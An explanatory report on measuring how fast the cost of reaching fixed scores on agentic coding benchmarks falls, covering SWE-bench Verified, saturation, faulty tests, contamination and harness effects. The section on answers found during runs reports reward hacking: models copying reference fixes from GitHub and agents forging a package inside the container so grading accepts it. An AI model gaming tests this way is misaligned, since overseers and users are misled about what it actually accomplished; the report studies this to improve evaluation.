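# Measuring algorithmic efficiency progress on agentic software-engineering benchmarks

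## What efficiency progress means for a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to work on software. It reads files, edits them, runs programs and uses the output to decide its next step. The software around the model, called its harness, supplies the tools, manages how much of the earlier work the model sees and ends the run. Researchers compare these agents on agentic benchmarks, which grade the result after a model has acted over many steps. The cost of reaching a given score has tended to fall as new models appear. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips and lower profit margins. The rest comes from better techniques and is called algorithmic efficiency progress.

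### One task from start to finish

SWE-bench Verified is one of the best-known agentic benchmarks. Its tasks come from a larger set that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues built for *SWE-bench* (2023) from GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code. Users report bugs there as "issues", and developers propose code changes as "pull requests". Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the projects had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of these for vague issues and unfair tests, and OpenAI drew 500 from those that remained.

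One of the 500 issues is a bug report for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The function kernS crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because it uses a variable before giving it a value. The report contains the lines that trigger the crash, the error message and little else.

To set up a task like this, the evaluator starts a container, an isolated software environment that holds the repository as it was just before the developers fixed the bug. The research group Epoch AI publishes ready-made containers for all 500 tasks. The model gets the issue text and access to the code. Much of the difficulty is finding the code to change. Across the original SWE-bench, the average repository has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, while the developers' fix changes about 33 lines on average.

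Anthropic has described a typical run by its older model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model looked through the repository's structure, then wrote and ran a short script that reproduced the reported bug. It changed the source code, reran the script to check the fix, and submitted its work after 12 steps. Other runs went past 100 steps, and some ended only when the model ran out of room for more text. An agent given the kernS bug would work in much the same way, starting from the failing call in the issue.

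The model never sees the tests used to grade it. After it submits its change, the evaluator runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it; for kernS, the test checks that the function now returns the right expression for the input in the issue. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix, and catch damage to the rest of the code. An attempt counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, and the benchmark score is the share of tasks solved. Most of the tasks are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that human annotators rated 39% of them as fixes of under 15 minutes and another 52% as taking 15 minutes to an hour.

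### A single question for comparison

A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions that the model answers once each, without taking any other action. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions in graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology, each with four options. One gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would be large enough to tell them apart. The model works through the physics in text and returns a letter. In a common implementation, Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the score is the share of correct answers. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports scores of 65% for experts with doctorates and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%.

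The two formats differ greatly in how much text a model has to process. Providers count text in tokens, units of a few characters, and charge by the token. When Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran Claude Opus 5 on both benchmarks, an average *GPQA Diamond* question took 5,000 tokens and 40 seconds. An average *SWE-bench Verified* task took 1.09 million tokens, about 218 times as many, and nearly ten minutes.

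*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that input tokens make up most of a coding agent's cost because the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. Over 12 steps, the model reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 12) = 156,000 tokens. Over 100 steps, it reads about 10 million, which is about 65 times as many tokens for about eight times as many steps.

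The bill grows more slowly than the token count because providers discount cached tokens, which they have already processed. *FlowPlan* (2026), a proposal for cheaper coding agents, points out that caching lowers the price but does not reduce the number of tokens. At Claude Opus 5's list price of $25 per million output tokens, a 5,000-token question costs at most 13 cents. The average coding task cost $1.29, so it could be as little as ten times as expensive as the question, even though it used 218 times as many tokens. Neither ratio directly measures computation.

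### Progress as a shift in a curve

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) formally defines algorithmic efficiency as the function *f* in *p* = *f*(*b*), where *b* is a compute budget, counted in computing operations, and *p* is the performance achieved with it. Progress means that next year's *f* gives a higher *p* for the same *b*. On a graph of performance against compute, the curve shifts left because any given performance takes less compute (the access effect), and up because any given budget gives more performance (the performance effect).

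A separate function, *h*, accounts for hardware. It gives the number of operations, *b* = *h*(*i*), that *i* dollars buy. Performance for that spending is therefore *f*(*h*(*i*)), so the dollar cost of reaching a given score could fall because of better algorithms, cheaper chips or both. Only the change in *f* counts as algorithmic efficiency progress. This includes any saving that doesn't come from the chips, such as one from better training data or model design.

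*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the first large estimate for language models, also treats one algorithm as twice as good as another if it reaches the same result with half the compute. The paper fits a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a set performance in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months.

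A single rate like this assumes that the whole curve moves left by the same factor, and it may not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. According to an essay in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter, the paper found that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations of training compute and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that scale. The efficiency gain therefore depends on where on the curve it is measured. Similarly, for coding agents, the cost of solving 50% of a benchmark may fall at a different rate from the cost of solving 80%, so an estimate means little without its score threshold, the score at which the researcher tracks the cost.

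### Why the evidence is in dollars per run

Training a model happens once and takes an enormous amount of compute, while inference takes a little each time somebody uses the trained model. Efficiency can improve in one without improving in the other. For example, a developer can train a small model for longer, or train it on the outputs of a bigger one, until it matches the benchmark score of a model that takes far more compute to run. Reaching that score then takes less inference compute, but the total compute used for training may well have gone up.

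Nearly all the public evidence on coding agents concerns inference. The Gradient Updates essay notes that a model's training compute is often unknown, and that public data on post-training, the later phase that produces reasoning models among other things, is too sparse to give a trend. Counting the operations in a run is nearly as hard for outsiders, because they need the model's size, which the companies behind the leading proprietary models rarely publish. They can see how many tokens a run used and what the provider charges per token. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the two to get the price of running a benchmark, and tracks that price over time.

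The result measures what users pay. It reflects *f*, *h* and any margin the provider adds, so a researcher has to remove the two non-algorithmic factors before calling any of the decline algorithmic.

### A fixed score and the best score

People who ask whether AI is getting cheaper may have either of two quantities in mind. One is the cost of reaching some fixed score. The other is the cost of whatever score is the best available at the time. These can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example:

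| Year | Lowest cost per task at a score of 60% | Best score available | Cost per task at the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | 60% | $1.00 |
| 2 | $0.20 | 75% | $3.00 |
| 3 | $0.04 | 85% | $9.00 |

The cost of a 60% score falls to a fifth each year, while the cost of the best score triples. Any given score gets less expensive, but developers keep spending more on compute to reach scores that nobody could reach before. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of inference falls tenfold while a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, so the record becomes ten times as expensive. Their estimates for real benchmarks show the same pattern, with prices falling severalfold a year at a fixed score and rising severalfold a year at the frontier.

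Efficiency progress means a fall in the cost of reaching a fixed score. The cost of the best score tells a buyer what the strongest agent will cost, but it depends on how much developers and evaluators are willing to spend. A small difference in score can also change it greatly. Vals AI last updated its SWE-bench Verified results in September 2026, having retired the benchmark because scores had bunched near the top. Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0% at $1.29 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.4% at $0.10, about a thirteenth of the cost. The difference between their scores is three tasks out of 500.

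### Reduction factors and halving times

Researchers state the rate in two ways. The annual reduction factor, *F*, is the number by which the cost at a fixed score is divided each year, so *F* = 5 means that the cost falls to a fifth. The halving time is the number of months in which the cost falls by half. If the decline is steady, a cost of *C* becomes *C*/*F*^*t* after *t* years. It has halved when *F*^*t* = 2, that is, after 1/log2(*F*) years, which gives

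halving time in months = 12 / log2(*F*).

If the cost falls by a factor of *F* each year, it halves every 12/log2(*F*) months. The halving time is 12 months for *F* = 2, about 7.6 months for *F* = 3, about 5.2 for *F* = 5 and about 3.6 for *F* = 10. A halving time of *H* months corresponds to *F* = 2^(12/*H*), so the eight months that Ho and colleagues found for pre-training correspond to a factor of about 2.8 a year. If *F* is below 1, the cost rose.

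Estimating an annual rate from a short record magnifies measurement error because the factors compound. A researcher who measures a fall in costs by a factor of 2.2 over six months will report an annual factor of about 5. If the true six-month factor was 3, the annual figure should have been 9.

Forecasters want this rate because it helps them estimate when an ability will become affordable. Suppose an agent can do for $500 a job that a person does for $20. At *F* = 5 the agent matches the person's price in two years, at *F* = 3 in just under three, and at *F* = 1.5 in about eight. The share of *F* that comes from algorithms also matters, because it helps show how much progress depends on more hardware. A chip shortage would slow progress if that share is small. If it is large, abilities keep getting cheaper even when the supply of chips stalls, and they spread to more people, which Pilz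 and colleagues consider a risk where the abilities are dangerous. Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute had contributed more to better language models than algorithms had. The two contributions may be hard to separate, though, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that the largest algorithmic gains appear only at large training scales. If so, some of what looks like algorithmic progress also needed the extra hardware.

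## Finding tasks that stay usable

To track the cost of a 60% score over several years, a researcher needs a benchmark on which 60% keeps the same meaning. The tasks and grading must stay the same, because changing either can move a score even if the models haven't changed. The best models must score well below the maximum, because evaluators tend to drop a benchmark once they can no longer distinguish the top models. The solutions must not be in the models' training data or accessible during a run. A pass must also mean that the agent did the task properly, because otherwise a cheaper pass may only reflect worse work.

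Benchmarks made from public code have soon stopped meeting these conditions. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and 18 months later it advised developers to stop reporting scores on it. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a set of longer tasks from the data company Scale AI, but withdrew that recommendation after about five months.

### Saturation

By September 2026, seven of the 86 models that Vals AI had tested on SWE-bench Verified scored 95% or more, so the company no longer runs it on new models. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that its leading models score too close to the maximum to tell apart. The harder tasks took longest to saturate. Human annotators had estimated that 42 of the 500 tasks would take one to four hours. GPT 5.2 solved 38% of these, Claude Opus 4.8 solved just over 70%, Claude Opus 5 solved 90%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all 42. Only three tasks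 had longer estimates, so almost nothing harder was left.

Saturation harms a ranking of the best models more than it harms a cost trend. A researcher can still track the price of reaching a 60% score when the leader scores 97%. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* for their repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, on which the top system scores 99.4%. They argue that most systems in use are weaker than the leaders, and that comparing costs makes sense only if every task is solvable and correctly graded.

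In practice, the trend can still overstate the lowest price of reaching a threshold. Once an evaluator stops testing new models, the record misses the cheap ones that would have set the next low price. Cheap models also start to score well above the threshold. According to Vals AI, GPT 5.4 Nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models, solves about 70% of SWE-bench Verified, so its cost is only an upper limit on the cost of reaching 60%. A weaker model might reach 60% for less, but developers have little reason to release one.

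### Tests that reject correct solutions

Progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed before scores reached the ceiling, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tasks caused the slowdown. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

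The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required one particular implementation. In a task from the Python project Pylint, the tests import a function called get_annotation, but the name doesn't appear in the issue, so an agent that fixes the problem with a function of another name fails. In a further 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, SymPy's developers fixed three issues in one change, and the tests cover all three, but the description includes only one.

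These faults affect 82 tasks, about 16% of the benchmark, and should have held scores down. An agent that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 84%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, so it failed only 15 tasks and passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had considered extremely difficult or impossible. It may have guessed some of the hidden requirements from the conventions of the surrounding code, or known them from its training data.

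SWE-Bench Pro had similar problems. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some were too easy because their tests covered so little of the requested change that an incomplete fix could pass. Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark, also audited SWE-Bench Pro's grading and reported 8% false positives and 25% false negatives.

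Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. Of the repairs, 228 fixed the grading software or the container. Another 119 mostly changed the instructions to include a requirement that the tests already enforced. For example, one task asked for a list of the applications on a Mac. The tests expected the name "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". No earlier agent had solved the task, and all five systems that the team checked solved it once the instructions mentioned the suffix.

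A repair like this improves the benchmark but interrupts the cost trend. An agent that scored 60% on the old tasks could score much higher on the repaired ones for the same money, so the old and new results don't belong in the same series. The repaired version was also close to saturation when it came out, with eleven systems scoring between 87.2% and 99.4%. On a smaller set of 51 hard tasks, the same systems scored between 52.9% and 98.0%, but each task in that set is worth about two percentage points.

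### Contamination

Many developers train models on code from the open-source projects behind SWE-bench Verified. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. OpenAI first noticed this contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that reviewers had judged almost impossible. One of them comes from the web framework Django, and its tests require a parameter, edit_only, that the issue does not specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

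OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about every task, with up to 15 turns to elicit memorized details. Each model could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both when given only a task's ID. This shows that the models had been trained on some of the benchmark, but OpenAI published only examples, not the share of tasks affected.

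In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how common data leakage is. They split each issue into small pieces of information and showed them to a model one round at a time, with no access to the code. Human experts checked its answers for correct details it could not have got from the text. Every model tested showed clear signs of leaked data on more than 65% of the tasks and could recall part of the fix or the tests on more than 18%.

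The team also disguised the repositories and ran agents on them again. Their software renamed files, classes and functions, for example changing "QuerySet" to "LedgerSuite". It also reordered the code, rewrote the part near the bug without changing what it did, and reworded the issue. As a control, the team disguised 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent issues, all newer than the model they tested.

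| Model and tasks | Score, original and disguised | Average input tokens, original and disguised | Increase in input tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 44.6%, 36.2% | 178,000, 466,000 | 3.2 times |
| GPT-5.4-mini, SWE-bench Verified | 46.8%, 35.6% | 66,000, 234,000 | 4.7 times |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 72.8%, 66.8% | 1.05 million, 3.70 million | 3.9 times |
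| GPT-5.4-mini, new SWE-rebench tasks | 17.3%, 17.3% | 144,000, 175,000 | 1.2 times |

The last column divides the average number of input tokens by the share of tasks solved. For the two models whose steps the team broke down, more than 80% of the extra steps were used to find the relevant code. In one Django task, the agent took 37 actions in the familiar repository and 217 in the disguised one, and submitted the same fix both times.

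Contamination can therefore lower the cost of a run as well as raise its score. If newer models have seen more of a benchmark than older ones, part of the measured fall in cost comes from memorization, and the annual reduction factor is too high. Chen and colleagues did not compare generations of models, so their figures cannot be used to correct a trend. The figures may also overstate the effect, because strange names may slow an agent down even where it remembers nothing. The control covers one model that solved only 19 tasks, which leaves little room to detect a drop. An agent that finds the right file quickly because it knows Django well is also more useful to people who work with Django, though this advantage would not carry over to a company's private code.

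Earlier work supports this. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual review by Aleithan and colleagues, who found that the issue text or comments contained a solution for 32.67% of successful patches. An agent can copy such a solution without having memorized it.

Developers have started to remove suspect tasks themselves. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that Anthropic screened three SWE-bench sets for signs of memorisation and excluded the flagged problems from its headline scores for Claude Opus 4.7. This reduces the risk that memorisation inflates a score, but the score then covers a different set of tasks from the one used for other models.

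### Answers found during the run

An agent with internet access can look up a fix it does not remember. This is a form of reward hacking, which means passing a task without showing the ability it is meant to measure. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those 351 tasks.

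With the internet blocked, some agents that could not download a software package they needed forged one inside their container. The original grading software ran in the same container, so it would have accepted the forgery even though it was not part of the submitted code change. Dan and colleagues also wrote a script that fixed nothing but replaced Python with a program that printed "PASSED", and it got full marks. They now apply each agent's code change to a fresh container and run the tests there.

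Copying an answer probably takes fewer steps than working one out, so reward hacking, like contamination, can make a high score appear to require little compute. Stricter rules then lower scores. Another team published a version of SWE-Bench Pro that blocks these leaks. Dan and colleagues report that 186 of one model's passes became failures on that version, while 15 failures became passes. Someone comparing scores across such a change could mistake the drop for a decline in the model.

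### What maintainers think of passing code

Even when a model passes sound tests without cheating, the project might not accept its patch. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, published a study of how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests were too strict.

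The maintainers did not know who had written each patch. They either accepted it or asked for changes, and gave their reason. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%.

By this measure, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers reviewed their patches than on the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some patches broke other code or did not fix the problem, while others were correct but badly written or did not follow the project's conventions. METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the agents can do, because each had only one attempt and did not get the feedback a human contributor usually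 would.

A constant gap between test scores and acceptance by maintainers would not affect the rate at which costs fall, though a 60% score would still overstate how much of the work is acceptable. If the gap were growing, part of the apparent saving would come from lower quality. METR found that acceptance by maintainers had improved more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5), but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) if the sample includes only models that were the best of their time. The evidence for a growing gap is therefore weak. METR also found GPT-5 much worse at code quality than Anthropic's models, so the cheapest model at a given test score may not be the cheapest at a given quality of work.

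METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but the two used different samples. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests are most likely to turn up. METR looked at patches that had failed the tests for any reason, most of them presumably wrong, and found a valid one for only one of 27 issues.

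An earlier METR study used 18 tasks from two other projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its runs. METR staff reviewed 15 of its patches and considered none ready to merge. The four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of work each, on tasks that had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, tries to grade whether a maintainer would accept a solution, as well as whether it works. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that each task has a list of requirements from one of the project's maintainers, and a solution that misses an essential one scores zero. Tests check some of the requirements and a language model judges others. One task asks for a single function that prints every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for only the first line of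 a long warning and printed the remaining lines another way. The user sees the same text either way, but the maintainer would not have merged the code.

This grading is closer to real work, but harder to keep constant. A researcher can rerun the same test suite in five years, but a judge model may no longer be available by then, and a new one may be stricter or more lenient.

### Six months of the Coding Agent Index

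The effect of all these repairs and replacements is visible in a single published score. Artificial Analysis, which tests and compares models, combines three benchmarks into its Coding Agent Index, with equal weight for each. One covers writing code, one covers work in a command-line terminal, and one consists of questions about how a repository's code behaves. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists eight versions between May and November 2026:

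| Version | Writing code | Terminal tasks | Repository questions and general rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May | SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-Atlas-QnA, scored by rubric |
| 1.1, June | DeepSWE 1.0 | | |
| 1.2, July | | | An answer must meet every criterion to pass |
| 1.3, July | | | Pass rule brought closer to Scale AI's own |
| 1.4, August | | Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 tasks | Reward-hacked terminal attempts score zero |
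| 1.5, September | DeepSWE 1.1, same 113 tasks | Terminal-Bench 4.0, 66 harder tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 judges the answers |
| 2.0, October | FrontierCode 1.1, 100 tasks | | GPT-6 Luna judges, with five votes per criterion; 127 criteria reworded |
| 2.1, November | FrontierCode-AA 2.0, 132 tasks | Terminal-Bench 4.1, same 66 tasks | New way of computing cost |

An empty cell means no change. The code-writing part used three benchmarks in turn, and the longest-lived, DeepSWE, lasted about four months. The questions stayed in the index throughout, but the rules for passing them changed twice in July, and the judge changed in September and again in October.

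Each of these changes had a sensible purpose, but each can move the index even if the agents stay the same. Suppose an agent scores 64% on one code-writing benchmark and 34% on its replacement. That component has a third of the weight, so the agent's index score drops ten points when the benchmark is replaced. A researcher tracking the cost of reaching an index score of 60 from May to November might conclude that costs had risen because the score became harder to reach partway through. Artificial Analysis presents the index as a like-for-like comparison of agents within the current set of benchmarks. A cost trend can use only periods in which nothing important changed, and four months is very little time from which to estimate an annual rate.

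The move from Terminal-Bench 4.0 to 4.1 caused fewer problems because only the grading software changed. Artificial Analysis had saved the output of earlier attempts, so it could regrade most of them without paying for new runs. Regrading works only when the tasks, the container and the time limit stay the same. Otherwise, the evaluator has to run the old agents again.

### What a new task costs to make

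A task needs a container that can run the project, tests that distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, and people to check both. For some purposes, it also needs a measurement of how long a person would take to complete it.

Building the container is the part that software handles best. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) fully automated the process for Python projects. It started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 repositories, and simple filters, such as requiring that the change include tests, left 153,400. A language model then read each project's files and wrote installation instructions, producing up to three versions per task and correcting them after errors. It got at least one task working in 31% of the repositories. After the same before-and-after test runs as in SWE-bench, 21,336 tasks remained, or about one for every 21 original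 pull requests.

Checking whether the tests are fair is much harder to automate. Three experts reviewed each candidate for SWE-bench Verified, or about ten reviews for every task that OpenAI kept, and the 2026 audit still found many faults. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on those experts' ratings to make similar judgements. It was right 67% of the time about whether tests were correct, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. On whether an issue was clear, it was right 79% of the time, slightly below the 80% for always giving the more common answer. The team publishes the model's ratings with the tasks as a rough filter.

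Writing tasks carefully by hand takes far longer. According to Lu and colleagues, the maintainers who wrote FrontierCode's 150 tasks spent more than 40 hours on each. That is over 6,000 hours in total, or about three years of full-time work for one person, and would cost over $600,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. After writing a task, the maintainer tries to pass it with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a good solution that differs from the original to see whether the grading accepts it. The maintainer also writes four solutions of different quality to check that their scores come out in the right order. A lead reviewer and a Cognition researcher then review the task and often send it back.

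Maintaining tasks also takes time. Dan and colleagues' 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the 200 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that an audit had flagged, about two hours per task. When they rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer who had never seen the task had to solve it from the new text before they released it.

Human timing is the easiest part to leave out. The time bands in SWE-bench Verified are estimates by annotators who did not do the tasks. Measuring the time properly requires people with the right skills and no knowledge of the fix to do the work, so timing three people on a four-hour task would take 12 hours of labor. A cost trend on one unchanged benchmark doesn't need these measurements, but they are useful for showing that replacement tasks are as hard as the old ones or for comparing an agent's price with a person's.

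### Remedies and what they do to a trend

**Private tasks.** Cognition does not publish the FrontierCode tasks, which keeps them out of ordinary training data and web searches, so the same tasks can be used for longer to measure a trend. But outsiders cannot check the tasks for faults, as they did with SWE-Bench Pro, and they depend on the owner to keep the benchmark running unchanged. FrontierCode had 150 tasks when Lu and colleagues introduced it in June 2026, and 132 by November, when it had reached version 2.0. The tasks are also not completely secret, because anyone who tests a model through its developer's servers sends the tasks there.

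DeepSWE falls between a private and a public benchmark. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects concerned, as Epoch AI explains, so no earlier model could have seen them. But Datacurve's *DeepSWE* (2026) offers all 113 tasks for download, so later models may train on them.

SWE-rebench keeps adding tasks from recent issues, so an evaluator can always choose some that are newer than the model. Badertdinov and colleagues also run every model themselves with the same harness and prompts. But each new batch may be easier or harder than the last. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified in Chen and colleagues' tests but only 17.3% of the SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026. Nobody can tell from these two scores how much of the gap is due to contamination and how much to harder tasks. To track the cost of reaching a fixed score over time, an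 evaluator has to run some older models on every batch or link the batches statistically.

SWE-smith, a system from some of the researchers behind SWE-bench, generates tasks automatically by putting new bugs into working code so that existing tests fail. This avoids the search for suitable pull requests and can produce many tasks. It could work well for measuring a trend, because batches from an unchanged generator should be about equally hard on average. It is unclear whether methods that fix artificial bugs more efficiently also fix the bugs people report more efficiently. Models can also learn patterns in the generated bugs if their developers train on the generator's output.

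Chen and colleagues' disguised tasks offer a compromise because they keep the same underlying bugs but use new names for each run. Scores and token counts differ from those on the original tasks, so a researcher would have to use disguised tasks from the start of the trend.

For measuring a cost trend, the most useful task set is probably a private one that its owner checks thoroughly and then freezes, with saved outputs in case the grading needs correcting. Outside audits could partly make up for the secrecy. Epoch AI launched a programme of benchmark reviews in autumn 2026 (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

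### Competition from training

Good coding tasks are also valuable for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Training on coding tasks requires the same containers, instructions and hidden tests as an agentic benchmark. Dan and colleagues list SWE-smith among the environments for training agents, and Badertdinov and colleagues built their process to produce tasks for both training and benchmarking. They publicly released more than 21,000 tasks as suitable for reinforcement learning, including the 294 they selected as a benchmark.

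A task used to train a model can't also reliably measure that model, so whoever pays a maintainer for 40 hours of work on a task has to choose how to use it. Training on the task can improve a product, while keeping it as a private test doesn't directly improve anything, and the test must be kept out of training for years before it can contribute to a trend. The same experienced developers can write both kinds of task, so demand for training tasks leaves them less time to write tests.

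Training may distort a trend even when developers keep the benchmark's tasks out of the training data. A model that has practised on thousands of GitHub issues with hidden tests may become quicker at that particular kind of work. Its cost per solved task would then fall faster on the benchmark than on tasks unlike the benchmark's.

Public tasks also become less usable as new models appear, because newer models may have trained on them. An issue from March 2026 can't be in the training data of a model that finished training in February, but it may be in the data of one that finished in June. To measure a three-year trend, researchers need tasks that stay private throughout or are newer than the last model in the series. If they use newer tasks, they have to run the oldest models on them too, which is possible only if the providers still offer those models.

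## Fixing the conditions and counting the cost of a run

A model's score and cost on the same tasks can vary widely with its harness, its reasoning setting, the limits on each run and the treatment of errors. If one of these changes between an old result and a new one, some of the apparent fall in cost comes from that change.

### A model and its harness

*SWE-Effi* (Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the harness matters by pairing five harnesses with three inexpensive models and running each pair on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. OpenHands and SWE-agent let the model choose each action, while the other three follow a script and call the model at fixed points. Agentless, for example, has the model narrow down the code to change, generates several candidate fixes and picks one by running tests. The table gives the share of tasks each pair solved.

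| Harness | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeRover | 12% | 28% | 38% |
| OpenHands | 12% | 20% | 34% |
| SWE-agent | 10% | 12% | 28% |
| Agentless | 26% | 28% | 48% |
| Agentless-Mini | 20% | 4% | 28% |

Each task is worth two percentage points, so the small gaps mean little. The large ones suggest that a harness's effect on the score depends on the model. Agentless-Mini scored 8 points more than OpenHands with GPT-4o-mini, but 16 points less with Llama-3.3-70B. Token use also varied between harnesses. With Qwen3-32B, SWE-agent read about 440,000 input tokens per task, while AutoCodeRover read about 56,000 and solved more tasks. An evaluator therefore has to record both the model and the harness with each score and token count.

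With stronger models, the harness seems to affect cost more than score. Dan and colleagues found this for open-weight models. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a similar result, in which the cost of a finished feature varied 2.5-fold across harnesses with the same model and review process.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report a much larger effect. They ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, every harness solved 48% or 50% of the tasks, but OpenCode used 1.15 million tokens per solved task and Goose only 28,000, a 40-fold difference. Much of this difference may come from how the tokens were counted. Goose's total is about 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for an agent that sends its whole conversation to the model each time. Vats and Golev had only a single total from Goose, and they mention token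 accounting as a likely part of the gap. They counted tokens the same way for OpenCode and OpenHands, which differed 1.4-fold with Qwen and 1.8-fold with MiniMax M2.5, at equal pass rates.

A researcher measuring a cost trend can run every model in the same harness or run each model in the best harness of its time. Using the same harness isolates the improvement in the models, but that harness may suit some models better than others. It also leaves out improvements in harnesses, which are algorithmic progress too. Using the best harness of each period includes those improvements but makes it hard to tell how much of the progress came from the models.

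Epoch AI uses a simple loop as its default harness for SWE-bench Verified and publishes separate results for Anthropic's and OpenAI's own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026 it upgraded the default harness, the containers and the token limits together. Scores rose significantly, so Epoch AI reran key models and dropped the older results from its default graph.

The reasoning setting, which controls how many reasoning tokens a model generates before it answers or acts, also needs to be recorded. More reasoning raises the cost of each call but can reduce the number of calls. In AutoCodeRover, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B generated 20,400 output tokens per task, compared with 14,500 for Llama-3.3-70B, but it made 15 calls instead of 38 and processed less than a seventh as many input tokens. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of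 reasoning, but it shows that a lower setting doesn't necessarily make a run cheaper. Artificial Analysis lists each combination of model, harness and reasoning setting as a separate entry.

### Limits on spending, time and memory

A spending limit changes both the score and the cost. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with no limit. It solves 55 for at most $1.50 each, averaging $0.90, and another five for $2.10 each. It fails the other 40 after spending $3 on each. The run costs $180, or $1.80 per attempt, and scores 60%. With a limit of $1.50 per attempt, the five expensive successes become failures, and every failure stops at $1.50. The run now costs $117, or $1.17 per attempt, and scores 55%. Cost per attempt has fallen by 35% with the same model and harness. Someone comparing an old run without a limit to a new run with one could mistake this for progress.

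A limit in dollars also allows more work as prices fall. Fan and colleagues limited SWE-agent to $1 per task. With GPT-4o-mini, it averaged 181 calls and 8.1 million input tokens per task, and solved 10% of the tasks. They attribute the many calls to the model's low price, which let it run longer before reaching the limit. Price can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-32B cost even less per token in their price list and averaged only 36 calls.

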